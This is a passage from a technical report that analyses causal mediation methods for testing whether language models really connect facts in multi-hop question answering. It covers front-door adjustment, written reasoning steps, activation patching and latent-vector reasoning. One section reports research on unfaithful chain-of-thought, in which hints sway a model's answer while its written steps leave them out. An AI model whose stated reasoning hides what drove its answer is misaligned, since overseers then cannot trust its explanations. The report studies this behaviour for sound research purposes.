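They therefore broke the chain by changing a name. In the Adler question, this would mean replacing Obama with another senator in the Obama paragraph but not in the Adler paragraph. They also made a version with the new name in both paragraphs, which altered the text but kept the chain intact. Models trained to tell original texts from broken ones ranked the original above this intact version in 81% to 94% of the MuSiQue test pairs, so they were responding largely to the editing. The same trained models responded strongly to the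 broken chain on 2WikiMultihopQA, but on a separate HotpotQA set, five of the six tested were again more sensitive to the editing than to the broken chain.

Guo and colleagues did not include the altered but intact text as a control in their experiments. Researchers could give BERT, with and without the method, both versions of each question and measure how well it finds the two supporting paragraphs. If the method made BERT depend more on the connection, its score should fall mainly when the names don't match. If BERT had only learned to distrust altered texts, its score should fall about equally on both versions. The two versions would need the same number of edits. In an experiment by Han and colleagues, a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal states preferred the intact chain in only about 30% of pairs when one version had two edited passages and the other had one,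 but in 68% when both had two.

A second control would train BERT on the same swapped and corrupted texts as ordinary extra examples, each with its own loss, without adding the runs together or subtracting a constant. If the DiRe scores fell just as far, exposure to the altered texts would be enough to explain the improvement without the causal equation.

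## The case for measuring the intermediate step itself

Researchers who remove evidence or subtract direct effects never observe the step that connects the paragraphs. They infer it from what is left over, and the node $K$ in Guo and colleagues' graph does not correspond to any measured part of the model. If reasoning is a mediator, researchers could instead define it as a path through the evidence, a series of steps that the model writes down, or a state inside the network, and then examine it directly. They can also change written steps and internal states to see whether the answer changes accordingly.

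### Front-door adjustment

Front-door adjustment estimates a causal effect when an unmeasured confounder affects both the cause and the outcome. In the usual example, a gene makes people more likely to smoke and also damages their lungs. Smokers would then be sicker even if smoking were harmless, and researchers can't correct for the gene without measuring it. But if smoking harms the lungs only by depositing tar, and the gene affects tar only by making people smoke, researchers can estimate the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on disease, and combine the two.

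With $X$ for smoking, $M$ for tar and $Y$ for disease, the formula is

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_m P(m \mid X) \sum_{x'} P(Y \mid x', m)\,P(x')$$

where $do(X)$ means that someone sets $X$ instead of merely observing it. The inner sum gives the risk of disease at each level of tar, averaged over smokers and non-smokers in their population proportions. The outer sum weights those risks by how often smoking leads to each level. The formula is valid if the mediator carries the whole effect of $X$ on $Y$, nothing unmeasured affects both $X$ and $M$, and comparing people with the same $X$ removes any confounding between $M$ and $Y$.

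Here are some invented risks of disease. Half the population smokes, and 80% of smokers have tar in their lungs, against 20% of non-smokers.

| | No tar | Tar |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Smokers | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In the raw data, 82% of smokers and 22% of non-smokers are ill, a difference of 60 points. The risk, averaged over the two rows, is 0.3 without tar and 0.8 with it. If everyone smoked, the rate would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, and if nobody smoked, it would be 0.40. Smoking therefore raises the rate by 30 points, and the gene accounts for the other 30.

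This conclusion depends on how we interpret the difference between the rows. Among people without tar, smokers have a risk of 0.5 and non-smokers 0.1. Front-door adjustment attributes that gap to the gene, but smoking might also damage the lungs directly, which would produce the same table. In a mediation analysis without confounding, the gap would count as a direct effect.

The estimate is therefore the total effect of the input with confounding removed. Unlike the NDE and the TIE, it doesn't separate the effect of the shortcut from the effect of reasoning. Under the formula's conditions, the NDE is zero and the TIE equals the total effect. The date-range shortcut in the Adler question doesn't fit this scheme well, because it is an effect of the input. Adding the Obama paragraph raises the probability that the model answers 2008. As with Counterfactual VQA, any confounding lies in the training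 data, and the methods below use the formula to guide the design of a model that is less sensitive to that confounding.

### Paths and sentences as mediators

*Causal Walk* applies front-door adjustment to fact-checking with several pieces of evidence. One claim in its data is that Shands Hospital in Florida has confirmed its first coronavirus case. To refute it, a reader combines two sentences of evidence, one placing the hospital in the University of Florida's health network and one in which that network denies having any cases. The evidence also includes a sentence about Facebook flagging the post as possible misinformation. That sentence occurs 85 times in the training set, mostly with refuted claims, so a model can use it as a shortcut.

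The model treats the claim and the evidence sentences as points in a graph. It starts at the claim and moves from sentence to sentence, and a small network sets the probability of each move. The probability of a path, $P(m \mid X)$, is the product of the probabilities of its moves, so a path with two moves of probability 0.6 and 0.5 has probability 0.3. The model keeps the three most probable paths, and a second network predicts a verdict from each one.

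The inner sum is harder to compute because it would pair each path with the evidence for every other claim. The method replaces all that evidence with five typical examples for each verdict. It also averages the scores before turning them into probabilities, whereas the exact formula averages the probabilities.

These are the accuracies, in percent. In Hard PolitiHop, GPT-4 has added misleading evidence about similar claims.

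| | PolitiHop | Hard PolitiHop | FEVER | Adversarial FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rival method | 78.0 | 76.5 | 87.4 | 61.9 |
| Paths without the adjustment | 77.0 | 77.0 | 87.9 | 60.9 |
| Full method | 80.0 | 79.0 | 90.2 | 62.1 |
| Full method, trained with evidence labels | 78.0 | 77.0 | 89.5 | 59.7 |

The adjustment adds 1 to 3 points. Almost all PolitiHop scores fall at half-point intervals, which suggests about 200 test claims, so the method's 2-point lead over the best rival there amounts to about four claims. On a version that balances supported claims against similar refuted ones, the method scored 57.0% and its nearest rival 52.1%, while guessing would score about 50%.

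Surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that training the model to move to the sentences annotators had marked as evidence made its verdicts worse. The paper's explanation is that the moves became too concentrated on a few sentences, which made early mistakes hard to recover from. That may be right, but it also means the paths that worked best were not those closest to the marked evidence.

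A more basic problem is that a model can produce a path without depending on it. In *Causal Walk*, the network that reads the path starts from a summary of all the evidence, and each sentence's representation already contains information from the others. The Facebook sentence can therefore affect the verdict without being on the path, which breaks the condition that the mediator carry the whole effect. The correct verdicts also train the network that chooses the path, so annotators' habits can influence the choice. Removing the adjustment lowers accuracy, but that doesn't show whether the verdict depends on the path. Testing this would require swapping in another path and keeping everything else the same.

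Other front-door methods use a language model's written reasoning as the mediator. *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that written reasoning no longer meets the standard conditions if observed variables interact with it, and adjusts for those variables. In *Debiasing LLMs in Knowledge-Intensive Tasks via Information-Gain Guided Front-Door Adjustment*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) object more broadly that the model writes the reasoning, so whatever biases its answers can bias the reasoning too.

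They use sentences from the document as mediators instead. A language model splits the question into simple questions, and a sentence scores well if reading it makes one of those simple questions more predictable:

$$IG(q, s) = H(q \mid \varnothing) - H(q \mid s)$$

$H$ measures how unlikely the words of the simple question $q$ are under the model, and it is computed first with no context and then after sentence $s$. For each simple question, the method selects the top 7% of sentences and presents them in the prompt as the main material. It then samples five chains of reasoning and takes a majority vote.

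Their theory concerns information about the answer, but this score measures information about the question. In the Adler case, one simple question might ask when the candidate left the Senate. A sentence giving a senator's dates would make that question more predictable, whether the senator was Obama or someone else. The method scores each simple question separately, so it could select both halves of the evidence without checking that they concern the same person. The model that reads the prompt, which also receives the remaining sentences, is left to make any connection.

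The method raised Qwen3-8B's exact match on HotpotQA from 50.6 with ordinary written reasoning to 52.8, and on the harder MuSiQue questions from 34.3 to 42.6. Much of this came from voting. A majority vote over five ordinary chains reached 51.6 and 40.3, so the rest of the method added 1.2 points on HotpotQA, or 12 questions out of 1,000, and 2.3 points on MuSiQue. The selection of sentences seems to matter on MuSiQue, because replacing the selection scores with random numbers lowered exact match to 37.1. But these results only measure accuracy, and a model that received better sentences could answer more accurately whether or not it connected them.

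CausalBridgeQA, by Jiang and colleagues, is causal in another sense. It extracts statements of cause and effect from the text and uses them to write a richer question, which it passes to a multi-hop system. Another component adds knowledge for questions that the system often gets wrong. Frontiers Journals' *New Approach to Multi-Hop Question Answering Enhances Robustness Using Causal Inference* (2026) reports gains on SQuAD, TQA and HotpotQA. Each SQuAD question comes with a single passage, so gains there don't necessarily involve connecting documents. A relation such as "the storm caused the flood" also describes the world, and extracting it doesn't tell us what caused the model's answer.

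### Written steps as the mediator

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought. For the Adler question, a model might write that Adler worked for Obama, then that Obama left the Senate in 2008. If these steps are the mediator, researchers can easily fill the missing cells of the earlier table, because they can pair any question with any steps.

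*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) measures the direct and indirect effects in twelve models. One of its questions is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. The researchers change Vulcan to Neptune and generate reasoning steps for both versions. In the Vulcan steps, one god rules the sea and the other fire, while in the Neptune steps both rule the sea. To measure the indirect effect, they keep the Vulcan question and insert the Neptune steps. To measure the direct effect, they keep the Vulcan steps and switch to the Neptune question. Each effect is the resulting fall in accuracy.

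Both comparisons start from the original question with its own steps. Paul and colleagues call the effects natural, but in this report's terms they are the total indirect effect and the total direct effect.

| Model | StrategyQA, indirect | StrategyQA, direct | GSM8K, indirect | GSM8K, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15.3 | 9.1 | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | 40.0 | 22.2 | 21.0 | 30.0 |

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, GPT-4 depended on the steps more than ChatGPT did, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it depended on them less. Paul and colleagues found in its output that GPT-4 often treated the inserted steps as mistaken and went on to write correct ones. A low indirect effect can therefore mean either that a model ignores its steps or that it notices they belong to another problem.

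They also trained models to depend more on the steps, partly by rewarding a different answer when the steps changed. For a 3-billion-parameter T5 model, the indirect effect on StrategyQA rose from 32.2 to 39.9. This is more direct than Guo and colleagues' training equation, because the loss acts on a mediator that researchers can read. But the training examples resemble the test, so part of the gain may come from practice at that task.

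Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to distinguish ignoring an error in a written reasoning step from correcting it. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and changed one written step, for example by replacing a 2 with a 7 or confidently asserting a wrong option. They then deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The model could carry the error through to a wrong answer, correct it openly, or reach the right answer without mentioning it.

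For Gemma-2-9B, the error carried through in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and 40.9% on the difficult BBH collection. The model's ordinary accuracy on the same tests was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it seems to depend more on its steps when the task is hard for it. Differences in the kind of alteration don't explain the pattern. Changes in wording carried through in only 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, while changes to numbers carried through in 64.5% on BBH's arithmetic problems. The pattern also appeared in a Llama model. A model trained specifically for reasoning carried fewer errors through overall.

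Counting wrong answers takes little judgment, but deciding whether a model ignored or corrected the altered step takes more. Jia and Mu used a language model to sort the other cases, and the share it classed as silently ignoring the change ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 97% of cases but matched the labeling model's three-way labels on only 76%, mostly because it had counted too many corrections. They also judged that on some BBH examples the tested model had ignored the altered step and gone wrong for another reason, so 40.9% may be too high. The tested models had at most 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, so the rates may not apply to those.

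Paul and colleagues found an apparently opposite pattern on GSM8K, where the indirect effect for LLaMA-3-70B fell from 67 points on two-step problems to 38 on six-step problems. But they replaced the whole chain with one for a different problem, whereas Jia and Mu changed one step and let the model continue. A chain about the wrong problem may be easier to recognize when it is long. Problems with more steps also aren't necessarily harder for a given model.

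*Breaking the Chain* (2026) is more consistent with Jia and Mu's findings. The models it tested wrote intermediate structures that matched their answers, but they didn't reliably change their answers when researchers edited those structures. The models depended less on the structure when they could solve the task directly. Edits were more likely to make a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right, so measuring the effect in only one direction could mislead.

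Even a large indirect effect may not come from reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) added hints to multi-hop questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain option. When the hint changed the answer, the written steps didn't mention it in at least 80% of cases. Mediation analysis showed that these steps, which many researchers would call unfaithful, could still carry part of the hint's effect. A model could write different steps because of the hint, then answer from those steps, without mentioning the professor.

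They argue that such an account may be incomplete rather than false. When they sampled up to 16 chains per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Hints hidden in formatting mostly went unmentioned no matter how many chains they sampled.

This supports using written steps as a mediator, but it weakens the case for equating indirect effects with reasoning. The professor's remark is a shortcut, and part of its effect is indirect. In the Adler question, a model could notice the date range, write a plausible sentence about Obama to justify it, and then answer from that sentence. Swapping the sentence would change the answer, and the whole change would count as reasoning.

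The main objection to using written steps is that they may not reflect what the model computes. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't evaluate the internal process. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) tested that process by replacing the network's internal states at the positions of the written steps. It then compared the damage with that from replacing matched control states. In some cases the difference was close to zero even though the text was plausible. Where the steps mattered, their influence was usually limited to a narrow band of layers.

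*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) compares text and internal states by preserving one while corrupting the other. For Qwen3-8B, internal states were the better candidate for the mediator on ordinary tasks, while the written text was better on tasks that the paper calls "constitutive". The paper also sets two useful standards for any proposed mediator. Removing it should do more harm than removing a matched control, and inserting the correct version into a failed run should fix the answer more often than inserting a random one.

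### The bridge entity inside the network

Activation patching, in which researchers record the activity of a network component in one run and insert it into another, comes closest to what the definition of the TIE requires. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give the general formula for the indirect effect of a component $z$ on an output measure $m$:

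$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

The input $x$ stays the same in both terms. $z_1$ is the component's normal state for that input, and $z_2$ is the replacement. If $z$ is the connecting step and $z_2$ comes from a run without the Obama paragraph, the result is the 0.9 − 0.4 from the first section, without having to assume a value for $b$.

The difficulty is choosing $z$. An entire layer is easy to replace, but its output contains everything the layer has computed, including any shortcut. Single neurons are more specific but often don't correspond to anything a person would recognize. Particular combinations of neurons may correspond better, but Mueller and colleagues explain that finding them requires additional tools, such as separately trained classifiers.

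*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gives a good example of the method with two-hop geography puzzles. Gemma-2-27B reads a list such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," and has to continue it with Ottawa. It could do this by identifying the city's country and then that country's capital. The country is the bridge entity, and the prompt never names it.

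To test whether the model represents the country, the researchers used a second kind of puzzle, whose answer is a telephone code. They recorded the model's state when the last place was Oshawa and the expected answer was Canada's code. They then inserted that state into a puzzle about capitals that ended with Florence. The model gave considerable weight to Ottawa, which was the answer to neither puzzle. If the state had contained only the answer to the first puzzle, the model might have produced a telephone code. The result is hard to explain unless the state represented Canada and the rest of the network computed the capital from that.

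Only two attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, produced most of this effect. In one set of tests, the researchers took the heads' state from puzzles about universities and telephone codes and inserted it into puzzles about cities and capitals. The capital of the inserted country then ranked among the model's top ten answers at least 73% of the time, and first more than 40% of the time. Without the insertion, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

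These results came from prompts with 20 examples. With only two examples, the same swap had little effect, even though the heads already distinguished countries to some extent. A smaller model with 2 billion parameters had a weaker and noisier version of the mechanism. Detecting the bridge entity therefore isn't enough, because a network can represent it without using it much.

The test would also need changes before it could work on HotpotQA. The geography puzzles supply no paragraphs, so the model must produce any representation of Canada itself. The Adler question comes with text that names Obama, so a model will presumably represent Obama whenever it reads his paragraph, whether or not it has connected him with Adler. Researchers would have to find an internal state that represents him *as the candidate Adler worked for*, replace it with one that represents another candidate, and see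 whether the model gives that person's dates.

A component found in this way may be only part of the mechanism. The two heads failed to put the new capital first in many tests, so other parts of the network presumably still favored the original answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of studies of multi-step reasoning, reports evidence that models often follow several routes at once. For instance, a model that is writing out steps may also work toward an answer directly, and the two computations merge in later layers. If one route can compensate for another, replacing a single component will underestimate its contribution to the normal answer.

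The survey nevertheless gives good reasons to examine the bridge entity. In some studies, early layers identified it and later layers used it to find the answer. Some answers were wrong because the model identified the bridge too late for the remaining layers to use it, and researchers could correct these answers by feeding later states back into earlier layers. When the subject and answer were directly associated, models often skipped the bridge. Pan and colleagues conclude that the field needs more causal tests in realistic settings, since much of the evidence comes from small models and artificial data.

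### Models that reason in hidden vectors

In models trained with COCONUT, the location of the supposed mediator is known in advance. The training gradually replaces written steps with hidden vectors, which the model feeds back into itself before answering. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested whether these vectors affect the answer by swapping them between unrelated MMLU questions. They did the same with written steps.

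| Model | Accuracy with written steps | Answers changed | Accuracy with hidden vectors | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8% | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3% | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4% |

Swapping the written steps lowered accuracy a lot, while swapping the vectors left it almost unchanged, so the answers to these MMLU questions depended little on what the vectors carried. But the models had learned to use the vectors on ProntoQA, a set of logic problems, and MMLU mostly tests knowledge. Pan and colleagues note that even written reasoning often brings little benefit on knowledge questions. The swap on MMLU therefore doesn't rule out that the vectors may matter more on logic problems like those in ProntoQA.

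In a second experiment, using HotpotQA, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write a passage for each question that was closely related to the answer but didn't state it. They added these passages to the training questions and trained the COCONUT version of LLaMA 3 8B on them. In testing, the model's accuracy was close to 100% when similar passages pointed to the right answer, 13% with no added passage, and nearly 0% when the passages pointed to a wrong answer. A version trained without the passages scored a little above 60% in all three conditions.

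The model trained with the passages learned to follow them and could barely answer without them. It had room for intermediate reasoning, and its training examples included up to six written reasoning steps, but it still learned a shortcut that always worked in training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the hidden vectors encourage this. After the first round of training, when the model still wrote its steps, about 20% of its answers followed a misleading passage. From the second round, when the vectors began to replace the steps, nearly all did. But the model had also seen the cue more often by then, and without a model that kept its written steps through every round, we can't tell how much of the increase came from the vectors and how much from the extra exposure.

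## Whether direct and indirect effects add up to the whole

Researchers who can't observe the connecting step have to find its effect by subtraction, which works only if the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Guo and colleagues state that the total effect of the question and the paragraphs is the sum of two natural direct effects, one through $K_1$ and one through $K_2$, and the effect through $K$. Simple algebra shows when this is true.

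### When the parts add up

Give each output three subscripts, for $K_1$, $K_2$ and $K$ in that order, with 1 for the factual value and 0 for the reference value. The output with everything in place is $Y_{111}$. The output with both direct routes on and the reasoning off, which Guo and colleagues replace with the constant $b$, is $Y_{110}$. The three effects are then

$$\text{NDE}_1 = Y_{100} - Y_{000}, \qquad \text{NDE}_2 = Y_{010} - Y_{000}, \qquad \text{TIE} = Y_{111} - Y_{110}$$

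The total effect is $Y_{111} - Y_{000}$. Subtracting the three effects from it leaves

$$\text{TE} - (\text{NDE}_1 + \text{NDE}_2 + \text{TIE}) = Y_{110} - Y_{100} - Y_{010} + Y_{000}$$

The right-hand side is the interaction between $K_1$ and $K_2$ on their direct routes, with $K$ switched off. The direct and indirect effects add up to the whole only if this interaction is zero.

In the Adler question, the direct and indirect effects can fail to add up to the total effect. A model can copy 2008 from the question, which feeds into both $K_1$ and $K_2$. Suppose copying raises the probability of 2008 from 0.1 to 0.4, whether it acts through $K_1$, $K_2$ or both, and reasoning raises it further to 0.9. The total effect is then 0.8. But the two direct effects are 0.3 each and the TIE is 0.5, so they sum to 1.1, which is more than any probability can change. The sum is too large because it counts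 the same shortcut twice.

Disconnected reasoning, which the method is meant to correct, also breaks the condition, because the model keeps the higher of two confidence scores instead of adding them. If a model gives "India" 0.8 from one half of the text, 0.3 from the other and 0 when it sees neither, its final score is 0.8, but the two direct effects sum to 1.1, so the additive decomposition fails.

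If anything depending on both $K_1$ and $K_2$ belonged to $K$ by definition, $K$ would have an effect of −0.3 in the India example, even though that model never combines two facts.

### What an accurate constant would do

Suppose the parts do add up. Then $Y_{110} = Y_{100} + Y_{010} - Y_{000}$, and nobody has to learn $b$, because the other outputs determine it. Putting this value into the training equation gives

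$$Y_{100} + Y_{010} + Y_{111} - Y_{110} = Y_{111} + Y_{000}$$

The two incomplete runs no longer appear. If the baseline $Y_{000}$ gives every answer the same score, only ordinary training on the full text remains. The method can therefore differ from ordinary training only if $b$ is a poor estimate of $Y_{110}$ or the parts don't add up. If the method reduces reliance on shortcuts, the product of experts described earlier explains this better, without needing the causal decomposition.

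The assumption behind the constant, that the model would guess with $K$ switched off, is also hard to defend. $K_1$ and $K_2$ are still on in that condition, and the method exists because they often let a model answer without reasoning. If the effects are additive and the baseline is constant, a $b$ that is the same for every question would mean that the shortcuts contribute the same total to every question, but a date range helps with the Adler question and is useless for most others. The constant is easier to justify in Counterfactual VQA, because it replaces only the branches whose input is missing.

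### An output set equal to a difference

Before they introduce the constant, Guo and colleagues define the effect of $K$ with an equation that reads, in the subscripts used here,

$$Y_{001} = Y_{111} - Y_{110}$$

The left side is the output the model would produce if only $K$ were active. The right side is the TIE, a difference between two outputs. If the outputs are probabilities, the two sides can't be equal for every answer, because the probabilities on the left add up to 1 across all possible answers and the differences on the right add up to 0.

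The method works with raw scores, where this contradiction doesn't arise. The equation would hold for them if the baseline were zero and $K$ added the same amount whether the direct routes were on or off. The second condition is a strong assumption because it rules out any interaction between $K$ and the direct routes. In the first section's invented numbers, the TIE was 0.5, but the output with only the connecting step in place was 0.2.

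The method computes only the right side, so the mistake doesn't change the experiments, but it does affect how one reads them. The left side suggests a model whose shortcuts have been removed, whereas the difference on the right depends on what the shortcuts had already contributed.

### Swapping paragraphs changes K

Getting $Y_{100}$ requires keeping $K$ at its reference value. The swapped run doesn't do that, because the network still combines the Obama paragraph with the accompanying text, so $K$ takes a new value, computed from the Obama paragraph and, say, text about a football club. The run therefore shows the paragraph's whole effect alongside that text, including any effect of combining the two.

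This would be harmless if $K$ had an effect only when it had both supporting facts. That is plausible for the swapped run, since the football paragraphs offer little to connect, but less so for the corrupted run, which leaves most of the paragraph's words intact. The model may still work out from the Adler paragraph that the candidate was Obama and find his dates in the damaged text, in which case some real reasoning would count as a shortcut.

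### An interaction that four runs can measure

There is an alternative that needs no constant. Researchers can run the model with both the paragraph and the remaining context, with either one alone, and with neither, replacing whatever is absent with a stand-in. The total effect is $Y(s,c) - Y(s^*,c^*)$. The effect of the paragraph alone is $Y(s,c^*) - Y(s^*,c^*)$, and that of the context alone is $Y(s^*,c) - Y(s^*,c^*)$. Subtracting both from the total effect leaves the interaction:

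$$I = Y(s,c) - Y(s,c^*) - Y(s^*,c) + Y(s^*,c^*)$$

Guo and colleagues already make three of these runs in training. The fourth, with neither input, is new.

If $K$ has no effect unless both facts are present, $I$ equals the TIE plus the interaction on the direct routes. $I$ therefore equals the TIE when that interaction is zero, which is also the condition for the parts to add up. Keeping the question in all four runs also removes the double counting in the copying example. The outputs become 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, so $I$ is 0.5, the same as the TIE.

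Here are four invented models. $S$ is the Obama paragraph, and $C$ is everything else, including the Adler paragraph.

| Model | $Y(s,c)$ | $Y(s,c^*)$ | $Y(s^*,c)$ | $Y(s^*,c^*)$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both facts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Needs only one fact | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Can use either fact | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Reasons, but also has a one-fact shortcut | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

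The first two rows give the desired results. In the third, either input is enough on its own, perhaps because a distractor also gives the date, so the two separate effects add up to twice the total. A negative $I$ is a sign of redundancy and can't be read as an amount of reasoning, which is never negative.

If half the questions in a dataset are like the first row and half are like the third, the average interaction is zero, even though half the questions need both facts. Researchers should therefore look at the spread across questions as well as the mean.

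The model in the last row is the most troublesome. With the full text, it identifies Obama through Adler and reads off his dates, but when the Adler paragraph is missing, it falls back on the date range. Its four outputs are the same as those of a model that never reasons, so no formula based on these four numbers can distinguish the two. The true TIE wouldn't help either, because if someone switched off only the connecting step, the shortcut would still produce 2008 with a probability of 0.9, and the TIE would be zero. Separating the two models requires making the shortcut and the reasoning lead to different answers, as Jiang and Bansal's decoys do.

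The comparison behind the DiRe score is roughly the full output minus the better of the two halves. The interaction is closely related to it:

$$I = \big[Y(s,c) - \text{better half}\big] - \big[\text{weaker half} - Y(s^*,c^*)\big]$$

With outputs of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the first bracket is 0.4 and the second is 0.3, so $I$ is only 0.1. As long as neither half does worse than the baseline, $I$ can't exceed the simpler difference. $I$ is stricter because it is based on the assumption that two shortcuts would add their contributions. The DiRe comparison is based on the assumption that the model would use the better one, and neither assumption is right for every model.

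The interaction also depends on how the paragraphs are divided between $S$ and $C$. If $S$ is a distractor, $C$ contains both supporting facts, and a perfect reasoner has outputs of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. The interaction is zero because all the reasoning takes place within $C$. The formula is informative only when $S$ and $C$ each contain one of the supporting facts, so using it requires knowing which paragraphs contain them. The DiRe probe has the same requirement.

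With three supporting facts, one could go further and use the three-way interaction defined by Bellavia and Valeri (2017), in *Decomposition of the Total Effect in the Presence of Multiple Mediators*. With 1 for a fact that is present and 0 for one that is absent, it is

$$Y_{111} - Y_{110} - Y_{101} - Y_{011} + Y_{100} + Y_{010} + Y_{001} - Y_{000}$$

A model that scores 0.9 with all three facts and 0.1 otherwise gets 0.8. But a model that has to combine any two of the three facts gets −1.6, which is lower than any model in the table, even though it can't answer from a single fact. The number of runs also doubles with each added fact, from four to eight to sixteen. Splitting the facts into two groups, as Trivedi and colleagues do, gives results that are easier to interpret.

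### The answer depends on the scale

Suppose each of two paragraphs independently makes 2008 more likely. The model's logit for 2008, the logarithm of its odds, is −4 with neither paragraph, −1 with either one alone and 2 with both. Each paragraph adds 3, so the interaction in logits is $2 + 1 + 1 - 4 = 0$.

Converted to probabilities, the same outputs are about 0.018, 0.269, 0.269 and 0.881, and the interaction is about 0.36, even though the model hasn't changed. Adding 3 to a logit of −4 raises the probability by about 0.25, while adding another 3 raises it by about 0.61 because the curve is steeper in the middle.

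An interaction can also appear in the logits but not in the probabilities. If the probability is 0.1 with neither input, 0.4 with either one alone and 0.7 with both, the probabilities have no interaction, but the corresponding logits have one of about −0.54. Measuring effects as ratios can also change the result. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which studies gender bias in language models, measures each effect as the ratio of two outputs minus 1. If an output is 1% with neither input, 2% with the first, 3% with the second and 6% with both, the first input doubles it, the second triples it, and the two together multiply it by six. There is then no interaction on a ratio scale, but there is an interaction of $6 - 2 - 3 + 1 = 2$ percentage points.

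Logits are probably the best scale for detecting whether a model connects facts. If two clues are independent given the answer, a model that simply weighs them will add their logits, so a nonzero interaction means the model did something else. The same independence justifies multiplying probabilities in Clark and colleagues' method and supports Guo and colleagues' decision to add raw scores. However, Guo and colleagues report DiRe scores on the scale of F1 and exact match, so an effect that is additive in training can look like an interaction in evaluation.

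The sign of the interaction doesn't always depend on the scale. If the Obama paragraph does nothing alone, $Y(s,c^*)$ equals $Y(s^*,c^*)$ and the formula reduces to $Y(s,c) - Y(s^*,c)$. Any scale that preserves the order of the outputs gives this difference the same sign. The model that needs both facts is one example, with an interaction of 0.8 in probabilities and about 4.4 in logits. When both halves have some effect and the interaction is modest, more than one scale is worth checking.

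### Interaction with and without mediation

Epidemiologists have a more detailed accounting scheme for interactions. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* reviews VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, published in 2014, which divides the total effect of a treatment as follows:

| Component | What the effect requires | Value in the first section's example |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | The treatment alone, with the mediator fixed at a reference level | 0.3 |
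| Reference interaction | Treatment and mediator together, where the mediator would have been present anyway | 0 |
| Mediated interaction | Treatment and mediator together, where the treatment produces the mediator | 0.4 |
| Pure indirect effect | The mediator alone, where the treatment produces it | 0.1 |

The TIE is 0.5, the sum of the last two terms. The reference interaction is zero in this example because the reference level chosen for the connecting step is the state it would have without the paragraph.

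The interaction $I$ between two parts of a text has an odd place in this scheme. Treat the Obama paragraph as the treatment and the remaining context as the mediator. Adding the paragraph doesn't produce the context, which is there already, so the last two components are zero. What remains is

$$Y(s,c) - Y(s^*,c) = \big[Y(s,c^*) - Y(s^*,c^*)\big] + I$$

The first term is the controlled direct effect, and $I$ is the reference interaction, which is pure interaction and involves no mediation.

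The graph can also be drawn with supplying the text as the treatment and with the Obama paragraph and the remaining context as two mediators. Bellavia and Valeri extend the scheme to two mediators, which gives ten components. Seven of them are zero here because the text can affect the answer only through its parts. The other three are the effect of the paragraph alone, the effect of the context alone and a joint term, which is again $I$. Bellavia and Valeri class all three as pure indirect effects. So the same $I$, computed from the same four runs, counts as interaction without mediation under the first graph and as mediation under this one.

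A more detailed breakdown can reveal effects that cancel, but it is harder to estimate. Bellavia and Valeri compared two drugs in 497 patients with schizophrenia and found almost no difference in negative symptoms, with a total effect of 0.01 points. The estimated controlled direct effect was −2.83, and a reference interaction involving positive symptoms was estimated at 2.78. These two estimates nearly cancel, but both 95% confidence intervals included zero.

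Neither version of the scheme gives the effect of $K$. Including $K$ means adding a mediator that depends on other mediators, since $K_1$ and $K_2$ affect the answer both directly and through $K$. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* considers such a chain, in which alcohol affects blood pressure through body mass and a blood enzyme, and body mass also affects the enzyme. Some of the possible components require body mass to have two values at once, one for its direct effect on blood pressure and another for its effect on the enzyme. Data can't identify these components without further assumptions, so the paper builds its decomposition from other components. $Y_{110}$ has the same structure, because $K_1$ would have to contain the Obama paragraph on its direct route to the answer and a stand-in for it on the route through $K$.

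### Why identification is easier for a network

An effect is identifiable if one can calculate it from data that researchers could collect. For the average natural direct effect, Pearl gives the following condition. There must be a set of background variables $W$, unaffected by the treatment or the mediator, such that

$$Y_{xm} \perp M_{x^*} \mid W$$

In words, among patients with the same $W$, the level the mediator would have without treatment does not help predict how a patient would respond if researchers set both the treatment and the mediator. If this holds, researchers can estimate the necessary quantities from an experiment that randomizes both. The direct effect is then an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each level of the mediator is without treatment.

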